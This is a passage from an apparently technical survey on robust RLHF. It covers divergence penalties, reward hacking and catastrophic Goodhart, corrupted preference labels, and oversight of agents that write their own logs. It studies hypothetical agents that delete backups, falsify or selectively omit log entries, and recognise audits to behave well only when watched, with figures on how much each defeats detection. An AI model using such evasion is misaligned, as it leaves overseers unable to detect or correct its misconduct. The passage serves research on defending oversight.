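These methods fit a developer whose labels are uncorrupted but whose future users may differ from past raters. Another survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes them as a hedge against shifted preference data. Recovering the true preferences behind corrupted labels is a different problem, and it can require giving high-loss records less weight rather than more. Suppose 1% of labels are flipped and have a loss of 6.9, while the rest have a loss of 0.1. Trimming the highest-loss records removes the flipped labels. Training against the worst case in a TV ball of radius 0.05 raises their share to 6%, and a KL ball of radius 0.06 has about the same effect.

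A ball wide enough to contain the honest data gives a valid upper limit on the honest average loss, but training can still leave the attacked topic uncorrected. This happens in the failed-tests example if raters agree on every pair outside that topic and up to 1% of the labels can change in the worst case. Changing a label that the model predicts with margin z adds z to the loss, so the worst-case changes are to labels the model predicts most confidently, which are outside the topic. Training lowers the model's confidence there to about 99% and leaves the prediction within the topic at 0.33. The average loss on honest data is low because the topic makes up only 1.5% of it.

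### What caution costs in experiments

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider balls around the whole dataset too cautious, because they guard against prompts and answers that will hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, trusts the pairs and puts a chi-squared ball around each preference probability q. The worst-case probability p satisfies

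(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

and lies on the side that the model currently considers less likely. If several raters vote on each pair about failed tests and a third of the votes are honest, q is 0.33. With ρ = 0.1, p can reach 0.48, so the policy ends up almost indifferent. It doesn't recover the honest preference, but it no longer strongly favours hiding failures. If there is only one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, the ball shrinks to a point, and the method becomes ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels first. An adversary who forges unanimous votes avoids the protection in the same way.

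Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Phi 3-mini, on a public preference dataset and moved the preference probabilities toward their opposites, as uniform flips would. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method that uses a KL ball. The table shows how often a reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
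|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

On this measure, both older methods beat DPO-PRO when 30% of the labels are flipped, contrary to the article's claim that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level. DrDPO's lead at 30% isn't clear evidence for KL balls, because the method relies on a heuristic approximation, as Kim and colleagues note. DPO-PRO's lead at 60% probably comes from learning less from the labels, which helps when most of them are wrong.

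A second experiment found a larger loss in performance from guarding against corruption that isn't there. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that decides which women receive phone calls from health workers. With 30% of preference labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons against the training data's reward functions, DrDPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% and DPO-PRO only 35.3%.

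Neither experiment concentrated the flips on one topic, and a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset to detect that attack. Trusted raters could relabel 20 pairs from each topic. They would disagree with about 13 of the 20 labels in the topic about failed tests, and covering 67 topics of that size would take 1,340 new labels. Relabelling 1,340 pairs chosen at random from the whole dataset would also turn up about 13 flips, but they would be scattered and look like ordinary rater error. The check by topic works only if the developer's topics match the adversary's. An adversary who flips labels wherever an answer mentions a certain company could spread the flips thinly over all 67 topics.

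## Limiting how far a policy moves from a trusted one

Corrupted labels make the reward too high for some behaviours, and training pushes the policy toward them. The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits how far it can go. Developers want this penalty to be large even when only a small share of the policy's behaviour is strange, whereas when fitting a model they want a small share of strange records to have little effect.

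### A rare harmful action

Suppose the reference policy deletes a customer's backups in one task out of a billion, the trained policy does so in one out of a hundred, and the two otherwise behave identically. For comparison, suppose a second trained policy differs from the reference only by opening 77% of its answers with a greeting, up from 50%. The table compares the two changes, using the *chi-squared divergence* as well as the earlier measures:

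χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ (p − q)²/q.

P is the trained policy and Q is the reference, so the deletions contribute 0.01²/10⁻⁹ = 100,000. The last column shows how often a policy could delete backups if the developer set the limit just high enough to allow the greetings.

| Measure | Deletions, 10⁻⁹ to 1% | Greetings, 50% to 77% | Deletion rate the same limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.01 | 0.27 | 27% |
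| H² | 0.005 | 0.040 | 8% |
| KL(policy ‖ reference) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Chi-squared | 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.002% |

TV is 27 times larger for the greetings than for the deletions, while KL is equal for the two. With the reference as the first argument, KL for the deletions is only 0.01, and it would be about the same if the reference never deleted backups. W1 for the deletions is 0.01 times the distance the developer set between a deletion and an ordinary action, so it helps only if the developer thought of deletions beforehand.

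This ranking is the reverse of the one for fitting, and both have the same cause. The policy that deletes backups is a Huber mixture of 99% reference behaviour and 1% deletions, so the earlier limits for contaminated data apply. The limits on TV and H² that stop distant forgeries from dominating a fit also keep the penalty for deleting backups in 1% of tasks from exceeding 0.01, however rare deletions were before. KL has no such limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old deletion rates, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. That faster growth would make chi-squared a terrible loss for fitting. With 5% of the records forged around 20, KL between the observed and honest data was 9.8, and chi-squared is about 10¹⁷¹.

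Moving one unit of probability from any action to any other raises a TV penalty by at most β. So if the best-scoring action outscores another by more than β, training moves all of the other action's probability to it, even if the reference policy almost never takes the best-scoring action.

### What a limit on chi-squared guarantees

Let g be any quantity that depends on the policy's action, such as harm or true quality, and let μ be its average under the reference. Because p and q both sum to 1, subtracting μ from g doesn't affect the difference between its two averages:

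average under P − average under Q = Σ (p − q)(g − μ) = Σ [(p − q)/√q] · [√q · (g − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first bracket add up to chi-squared, and those of the second add up to the variance of g under the reference. Therefore

|change in the average of g| ≤ √(χ²(P ‖ Q) · variance of g under Q).

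*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a similar result, with 1 + χ² in place of χ² and the average of g² in place of the variance.

The developer doesn't need to know what g is. If chi-squared is 0.29, no quantity's mean can move by more than 0.54 of its standard deviation under the reference, and this holds even for harms that nobody has thought to measure.

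The counterpart for TV is

|change in the average of g| ≤ TV · (highest value of g − lowest value of g),

which needs a bounded g. If a deleted backup counts as 10,000 units and nothing is worse, a TV of 0.01 lets average harm rise by 100 units. If there is no worst outcome, TV guarantees nothing. Hellinger distance has a similar bound that doesn't need a bounded g, but it involves the average of g² under the trained policy as well, which the developer doesn't control.

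For KL, the bound holds for every λ > 0:

average of g under P ≤ [KL(P ‖ Q) + ln(average of e^(λg) under Q)]/λ.

If g is normally distributed under the reference, its average can rise by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, or 0.55 for a KL of 0.15. This bound is about as good as the chi-squared one. But if extreme values of g are too common, the average of e^(λg) is infinite for every λ, and the bound no longer limits how far the average of g can rise.

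### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case KL itself fails, not just the bound. The paper defines the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, for any target M and any limit on KL, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above M.

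The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down all other probabilities slightly. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the answers now scores above t. If F(t) was the original probability of exceeding t, the KL is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

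For example, suppose that under the trusted policy the reward is always at least 1 and exceeds any t ≥ 1 with probability t⁻³. Rewards above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million. A new policy that raises their probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the trusted policy. One that instead raises the probability of rewards above a billion to 10⁻⁷ increases the average by 150, with a KL divergence of 0.000005 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 10⁸ in the first case and 10¹³ in the second. The reward's variance under the trusted policy is 0.75, so a developer who limited chi-squared divergence to 0.0003 would keep the increase in average reward to at most 0.015.

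Chi-squared can fail too. If the tail is t⁻² or heavier, the variance is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

The policy in the first case answers as the reference does 99.999% of the time, so its typical answers are no better despite the enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think KL and reward are more likely to grow together during ordinary training. They are more worried about a developer who holds KL at a fixed value, because the policy's rare exploits could then become more extreme while its other answers get worse.

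Kwa and colleagues also show that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Developers can bound a reward by clipping it, as they do with scores in Atari games. But a trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a ruinous one if both fall below the clipping limit.

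Independence is the weaker of these assumptions. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where utility is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and zero on average, but selecting for higher and higher proxy reward selects for large errors, so average utility levels off, whereas it would keep rising if the error were independent of utility. They give the limit as 0, though the calculation seems to give 1.

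In 2024 they also measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL of 13.35 nats. These results are reassuring about those two models, but more recent attacks, described below, have been more successful.

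### Adding chi-squared to preference training

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) turned the chi-squared guarantee into a training method. A reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, so its average error on such answers is small. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average error on another policy's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the reference's answers. If that root-mean-square error is 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for a policy with a chi-squared of 0.29. For the policy that deletes backups, the limit is 32, which is too large to guarantee anything. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy from moving to where the reward model could be badly wrong.

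χPO changes one line of DPO. Let w be the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a). DPO represents the reward of an answer a as β ln w plus a constant. χPO replaces ln w with w + ln w, which corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a faulty reward model scores deletions 1.6 higher than other actions. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of a deletion by e¹⁶, or about 9 million. If the trusted policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting, the new policy has a 0.9% chance. Under the mixed penalty, w + ln w rises from 1 to 17, where w is the ratio of the new policy's probability of deleting to the trusted policy's. This makes w about 14, so the chance of a deletion rises to only about one in 70 million. In general, if rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach about e^(R/β) under KL but only about 1 +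 R/β under the mixed penalty.

An example from the paper shows the effect on average reward. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer worth 1 and a terrible answer worth 0 with probability 0.5% each, and the other 49% of its answers are also worth 0. A dataset of 100 labels may well contain neither of the rare answers, so the reward model can mix them up. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy then gives the terrible answer 60% of the time and averages a true reward of 0.20, which is worse than the reference's 0.255. With the same faulty reward model, the policy trained with the mixed penalty gives the terrible answer 3% of the time and averages 0.47.

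Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
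| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods perform within the margin of error of each other. At equal β, χPO applies a stronger penalty by design, so part of the gap at β = 0.005 comes from that strength rather than the choice of divergence. The experiment does support the claim that a badly chosen β or too much training harms χPO much less than the other method. This is valuable to a developer who has no trusted score for tuning β.

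### Penalising where a policy ends up

When an agent takes many steps, penalizing each choice separately can miss the cumulative effect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of an insulin controller whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. It learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each choice looks similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states each policy visits and actions it takes over time.

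They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over what the reference policy encounters. After rescaling both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 there, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². The chi-squared inequality limits how far the remainder's average can move, so

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]/r.

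With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared of 0.29, the first 0.32 of proxy gain might be spurious. The proxy can rise by at most 0.54, and a rise that large would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost none of the penalties on single-step choices can give such a guarantee.

They trained policies in five settings, each with a proxy reward that training can exploit. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty learns to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway move faster. In the chatbot setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

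| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
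| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Any penalty is far better than none, but whether it compares actions, states or both usually matters more than which divergence it uses. In the pandemic and glucose settings, penalties on actions bring almost no improvement over the reference, whichever divergence they use. Chi-squared beats KL in all four settings where both cover states and actions, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. On actions alone the two are nearly tied, and the difference of 0.13 in the chatbot setting is smaller than the spread between KL runs (0.27). When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised states alone, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic settings.

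The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which developers normally can't observe, although the theory suggests a strength based on r.

### Analyses and tests from 2026

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse training in which new preference labels keep arriving and the penalty can be any of a broad class of f-divergences. After T labels, the policy's shortfall is of order 1/T for every divergence in the class. The slope of f must be invertible and undefined at zero, which excludes TV and pure chi-squared but includes the sum of chi-squared and KL. A constant in the bounds is 1 for KL, less than 1 for this sum, and at least 1 for KL with the reference first. In simulations with 10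 possible actions, policies trained with the sum also had a smaller shortfall than those trained with KL.

This only weakly supports chi-squared as a protection. Wu and colleagues measure how far each policy falls short of the best policy under the same penalty, and they assume that the labels come from the true reward. Their results therefore concern how fast a policy learns from uncorrupted labels, and corrupted ones could still mislead it.

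*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test using *Rényi divergences*, a family with an order α. The divergence becomes KL as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), which is 11.5 for the policy that deletes backups. For rewards with tails like e^(−x^θ), which can be heavy, the paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward. The theorem doesn't cover power-law tails such as t⁻³, but the chi-squared inequality still applies to them if the variance is finite.

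They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores, raised to powers of up to 10 with their signs kept. This preserves the ranking of the answers but makes extreme scores far more extreme. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. With a KL penalty and these heavier-tailed rewards, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept increasing. With penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores rose and levelled off.

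In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from an attack. The policy learned to produce token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly, even when they decoded to nonsense. An independent reward model's scores again rose and then fell under KL, but levelled off under divergences of orders 2 and 4. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore have a much heavier tail once a policy learns to exploit it.

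However, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders were also stronger penalties. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse, but they didn't test one.

They also analyse *best-of-n* sampling, in which the developer draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. This can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n, so with n = 100, deletions rise from one in a billion to at most one in ten million. KL is about 3.6 nats for best-of-100 and 0.15 for the policy that deletes backups in 1% of tasks, so a developer who relied on KL would consider best-of-100 a much larger departure. Chi-squared reverses the order, at about 49 for best-of-100 and 100,000 for the policy that deletes backups.

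### What stronger penalties block

A divergence can't distinguish harmful new behavior from useful new behavior. Suppose the reference policy finds a certain valid proof strategy in one attempt out of a million, and training could raise this to one in two. The KL divergence would then be 6.2 nats and the chi-squared divergence 250,000, more than for the deletions.

KL penalties already have this drawback. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that models trained without one improved more on a mathematics benchmark, because the penalty keeps a policy away from reasoning steps to which the reference model assigns low probability. But the penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and calibration. For image generators, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but also limited performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that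 gradually strengthening the penalty on Pythia 1B improved safety but reduced exploration.

Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts that improved reasoning without it, and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that doesn't repair the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward policies where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, since the reward tends to be more accurate there. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than a KL penalty. These approaches seem reasonable when a program can check the answers, but a developer who suspects the reward is corrupt has more reason to keep a penalty.

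Chi-squared also works poorly for long texts, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent tokens, whereas KL adds. If a slight change of style contributes a chi-squared of 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a KL of about 5 nats and a chi-squared of about 21,000. A chi-squared limit loose enough to allow that change would also let deletions rise to about 0.5%. Chi-squared is also harder to estimate during training, because 50 sampled answers contain no deletion 60% of the time, and each deletion that does appear enters the average with a ratio of 10 million.

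### What the penalty has to trust

An important advantage of a penalty on actions over the scores and tests discussed earlier is that the developer computes it from the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. A misleading summary of the policy's work doesn't change those probabilities. By the data-processing inequality, a limit on the divergence between whole texts also limits how much the models can differ in how often they produce any category of text, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which actions are harmful.

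However, the developer has to trust the reference. If the reference already deletes backups in 1% of tasks, a policy that does the same is not penalized for it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about reward hacking: a KL penalty limits how much the probability of a hack can change, so that probability is sure to be small only if the reference rarely hacks.

The same applies to a developer who periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, as some training methods do. Seven tenfold increases would raise the rate of deletions from one in a billion to one in a hundred. If the developer replaced the reference after each increase, no single step would have a chi-squared above about 0.08, but comparing the final policy with the original reference would give a chi-squared of 100,000.

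The developer also has to trust that comparing actions captures the differences that matter. An agent might edit a cleanup script so that it deletes backups, then run the script as often as the reference policy does. A penalty on actions would reflect the edit only if the reference would rarely have made it. A penalty on visited states could also reflect the missing backups, but the developer can't compute it from the models' probabilities alone. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a critic on records of the states each policy reached, so the developer again needs trustworthy records.

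## When the policy under oversight produces the data

The methods described so far for handling corrupted data assume that an adversary controls a small, fixed share ε of the records. That assumption is plausible for an election poll in which a few people lie, but less so for an agent that writes every entry in its own log, can read the log before anyone else does, and may later be retrained on it.

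### An adversary that reads the log first

Under *adaptive contamination*, the adversary sees the whole honest sample of n records and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary records. An *oblivious* adversary must act before the sample is drawn, by picking any distribution within ε of the honest one in total variation. The overseer then receives independent draws from that distribution.

An adversary gains the most from seeing the sample first when the overseer's method relies on coincidences. Suppose an overseer estimates how many customers an agent serves by counting pairs of tasks that come from the same customer. Among 10,000 tasks there will be about 100 such pairs if the agent has half a million customers, and about 50 if it has a million. An adaptive adversary who can delete 1% of the log can remove one task from each of 50 pairs, so the overseer estimates a million customers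 when there are half a million. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which customers will come up twice, so its deleting 1% of the tasks hardly changes the count.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that an overseer facing this kind of problem needs far more records when the adversary deleting them is adaptive rather than oblivious. If there are at most K possible customers, the overseer needs about √K records in the oblivious case and about K in the adaptive case, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million possible customers, that is roughly a thousand and a million records, respectively.

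Their main result is that the gap is never much worse than this. If a procedure works on n records against an oblivious adversary, the overseer can protect it against the adaptive version of that adversary by collecting a larger number m of records, picking n of them at random, and running the procedure on those. For any yes-or-no check of the procedure's output, the highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can then bring about differs by at most δ from the highest that the oblivious adversary can bring about in the original procedure.

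Random selection works because the adversary doesn't know which n records the overseer will pick, so it can't respond to coincidences among them. The proof is short for a log with only a few types of entry. In a very large honest log, the share of each type is close to its true probability, so the altered log is a distribution within about ε of the true one. Picking a few records from it at random is almost the same as drawing them independently from that distribution, as happens with an oblivious adversary. The proof is much harder for records that almost never repeat, such as free text.

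The sample cost is high. The theorem requires m to be of order

n³ (ln d)² / δ⁴,

where d is the number of things into which the adversary could turn a given record. An adversary who can only keep or delete records has d = 2. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, m is then about 5 billion, leaving out a constant factor. If the adversary can substitute any text of 1,000 tokens, (ln d)² alone is above 100 million. The customer example shows that some problems need about n² records, so the true worst-case cost lies between n² and n³ as far as n is concerned. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset from the adversary adds little robustness, which is true in principle, but an overseer with a few thousand records can't rely on this theorem.

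The result also requires both adversaries to have the same budget, which adds up record by record, and the honest records to be independent draws. An agent's log may well violate independence, because a mistake in one task can affect the next. The possible records must also form a finite set, though an overseer can round continuous measurements to get one.

When a log has a fixed list of entry types, letting an agent read it before falsifying entries adds little to the danger, provided the agent can't falsify much of it. The same was true of the tests described earlier. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that the observed share of each type is the best possible estimate, up to a constant factor, even when the adversary reads the sample first. The error due to corruption is of order ε in TV and √ε in Hellinger distance, as under Huber's model. With four types and 10,000 entries, and again leaving out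 constants, the corruption error in TV exceeds ordinary sampling error once about 200 entries are false. In Hellinger distance, about four false entries are enough.

### When half the records or more may be false

It is hard to justify assuming that only a small share ε of the data is corrupted when the policy writes every record of its own behaviour, because it could falsify all of them. An overseer who sets ε = 5% assumes that the policy reports honestly on 95% of its work, but whether the policy reports honestly is part of what the overseer wanted to find out.

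Once the false share can reach one half, no fitting rule can separate the honest records from the false ones. Suppose half of an agent's logged task times follow N(0,1) and the other half follow N(20,1). The log is the same whichever half is honest, so any single estimate of the honest centre is wrong by at least 10 in one of the two cases. This is why no estimator of a centre has a breakdown point above one half. The 2ε guarantee for minimum TV fits also becomes uninformative at ε = ½, where it allows a TV of 1, the maximum possible. When more than half of the records are false, a rule that follows the majority fits the false records.

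*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that when only a share α of the records is honest, and α is below one half, an overseer can still produce a short list of candidate estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. For the log above, the list would be 0 and 20. The method works more generally because forged records that resemble the honest ones can't move the estimate far, while those that differ form a separate group that gets its own candidate. If the honest data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best candidate for the mean is within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At α = 20%, that is 2.2σ.

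The overseer still has to find the right candidate on the list, and a few verified records can be enough. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified records proportional to ln m. In the example, a single record is nearly always enough, since an honest task time near 0 rules out a centre of 20. The number needed can also be independent of the amount of untrusted data. *A Data Prism* (2017) considers a large group of raters who each answer a few yes-or-no questions, where only a share α of the raters are reliable. The number of verified answers needed depends on α and the accuracy required, but doesn't grow with the number of questions.

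More accurate answers need much longer lists. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that for normal data with variance 1 in every direction, getting within a distance a of the true mean requires a list of about

L = exp(C · ln²(1/α) / a²)

candidates, where C is a constant, and that about ln L / a² verified records are then enough to choose a good one. With α = 25%, a = 0.5 and C set to 1 for illustration, the list has about 2,200 candidates and the overseer needs about 31 verified records. That number stays the same however many measurements each record contains. Averaging verified records alone would take about 400 of them for records with 100 measurements each, and 40,000 for records with 10,000. At a = 0.1, however, the combined method needs about 19,000 verified records. Simple averaging needs only 10,000 for records with 100 measurements,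 so there the untrusted data would bring no saving.

These results still require that some share of the untrusted records be a random sample of honest ones. Selective omission violates this requirement. If an agent deletes backups in 1% of its tasks and omits all of those tasks from a long log, no sizeable part of the log is a random sample of what the agent did, because a random sample of that size would include deletions. In these theorems, α is then close to zero, even though the log is within 0.01 of the honest one in TV. An overseer who expects omissions should therefore treat a small, independently verified sample as the main evidence and the agent's log as a supplement.

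### When today's records train the next policy

The theory so far concerns one dataset and one decision. But oversight data usually feed back into training, so errors from one round can affect the records of the next.

Even a single round of reinforcement learning leaves an error that more data can't remove. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) considers an adversary who knows the data and the training algorithm and can change a share ε of what the algorithm observes. For any algorithm, there is some task on which it falls short of the best policy by more than about

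ε / (2(1 − γ))

with probability at least one in four. Here γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The proof uses two environments with different best policies, and the adversary makes one look like the other. At ε = 1%, the limit is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.5 for γ = 0.99, so an agent that plans further ahead can lose more to the same amount of corruption.

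In *performative* reinforcement learning, the environment reacts to each policy the developer deploys. For example, a chatbot can change what its users like, and their reactions become the next training data. The usual goal is a *performatively stable* policy, one that is the best response to the environment its own deployment creates. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) add Huber contamination to each round of retraining. They prove that repeated retraining with robust gradient estimates produces policies that converge to within an error proportional to √ε of a stable one.

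The proof requires a limit on how strongly the environment reacts to a change in the policy. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction a of each round's error carries over to the next, and each round adds a new error of 0.1, which is √ε at 1% corruption. The total settles at 0.1/(1 − a), which is 0.2 for a = 0.5 and 1 for a = 0.9. If a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing, however robust each round is.

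Pollatos and colleagues also assume that ε stays the same in every round, which would be false if the policy learned to corrupt more of its data each time, and that the data cover every state and action, which would be false if the policy stopped taking revealing actions. The theory guarantees only that retraining stops changing the policy, which an overseer could easily mistake for evidence that the policy is good. For example, flattery may be a chatbot's best response to users it has taught to enjoy flattery.

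### When honest and deceptive systems leave the same records

Some deception leaves no trace in the data at all. Let h be an honest policy and g a deceptive one that acts exactly like h wherever somebody observes it. If the overseer's records come only from observed situations, h and g give every possible record the same probability, and the same holds for any collection of records, however large. So

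D(records of h, records of g) = 0

for KL, TV, Hellinger distance and W1, whatever distance between outcomes W1 uses. Even the best possible test between the two policies is therefore no better than tossing a coin. A cleverer critic or a learned embedding can't help either, since any score computed from the records has the same distribution for both policies.

This limit is stronger than the one at half the data, where the overseer could at least see two groups of records and ask which was honest. Here the records contain no anomaly to investigate. Another divergence can't supply the missing information, because a divergence only summarises a difference between distributions that is already visible in the records.

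Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, distinguishes a confused system, which misunderstands its task and acts on that misunderstanding all the time, from a deceptive one, which understands the task but pursues a different goal when nobody is watching. In Young's example, two AI systems look after gardens for owners who want native plants. One plants imported tulips in hexagons because it has the wrong idea of beauty, and the other replaces the native plants with grass between the owner's visits. An owner who visits only occasionally might not be able to tell which problem they have.

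Young proposes measuring the mutual information between a system's behaviour and whether somebody is observing it, given the system's goal. The measure is zero for the misguided gardener and positive for the deceptive one. This defines the problem well but doesn't solve it. If a policy misbehaves in 1% of unobserved cases and never in observed ones, the TV between its observed and unobserved behaviour is 0.01, but calculating that requires a sample of the unobserved behaviour, which the overseer lacks. Young suggests evaluations at unpredictable times and tests that a system can't detect.

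### What random audits can establish

Suppose a policy misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and an overseer picks tasks at random and checks each one thoroughly enough to recognise misconduct. The probability that 300 audits catch at least one case is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Now suppose the policy recognises 90% of the audits and behaves well in them. Only one audit in ten can then reveal misbehaviour, so the chance of catching a case falls from 1% to 0.1% per audit, and 300 audits have a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. Raising that chance back to 95% takes about 3,000 audits.

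| Share of audits the policy recognises | Chance that 300 audits catch a case | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 300 |
| 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 90% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

The numbers in the last column are about 3 divided by the TV between this policy's audit results and those of a policy that never misbehaves. That TV is 0.01 times the share of audits the policy doesn't recognise. KL with the misbehaving policy first is again infinite in every row except the last. This doesn't help, because at 90% recognition, 300 audits contain no misconduct 74% of the time. All the measures therefore depend on misconduct, which is rare, appearing in the audits.

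Clean results are just as sensitive to how often the policy recognises an audit. If 300 audits find nothing and the policy couldn't recognise any of them, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the misconduct rate is below 1%. If the policy could have recognised up to 90% of them, the overseer can only conclude that the rate is below about 10%. The recognition rate is usually unknown, and the overseer can't estimate it from the audits alone, because a high recognition rate and good behaviour both produce clean audits.

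Preventing the agent from recognizing audits seems more promising than running ten times as many. One way is to choose which tasks to audit after the agent has finished them. For example, if the agent can't alter a storage provider's list of backups, the overseer can check 300 randomly chosen past tasks against that list to see whether the backups still exist. Nothing distinguished those tasks from the others while the agent was working on them. The agent might still behave better on every task because any of them could be checked, but that would be a success for oversight. The method only works for misconduct that leaves a trace outside the agent's control, so it would catch a deleted backup but might miss misleading advice given in conversation.

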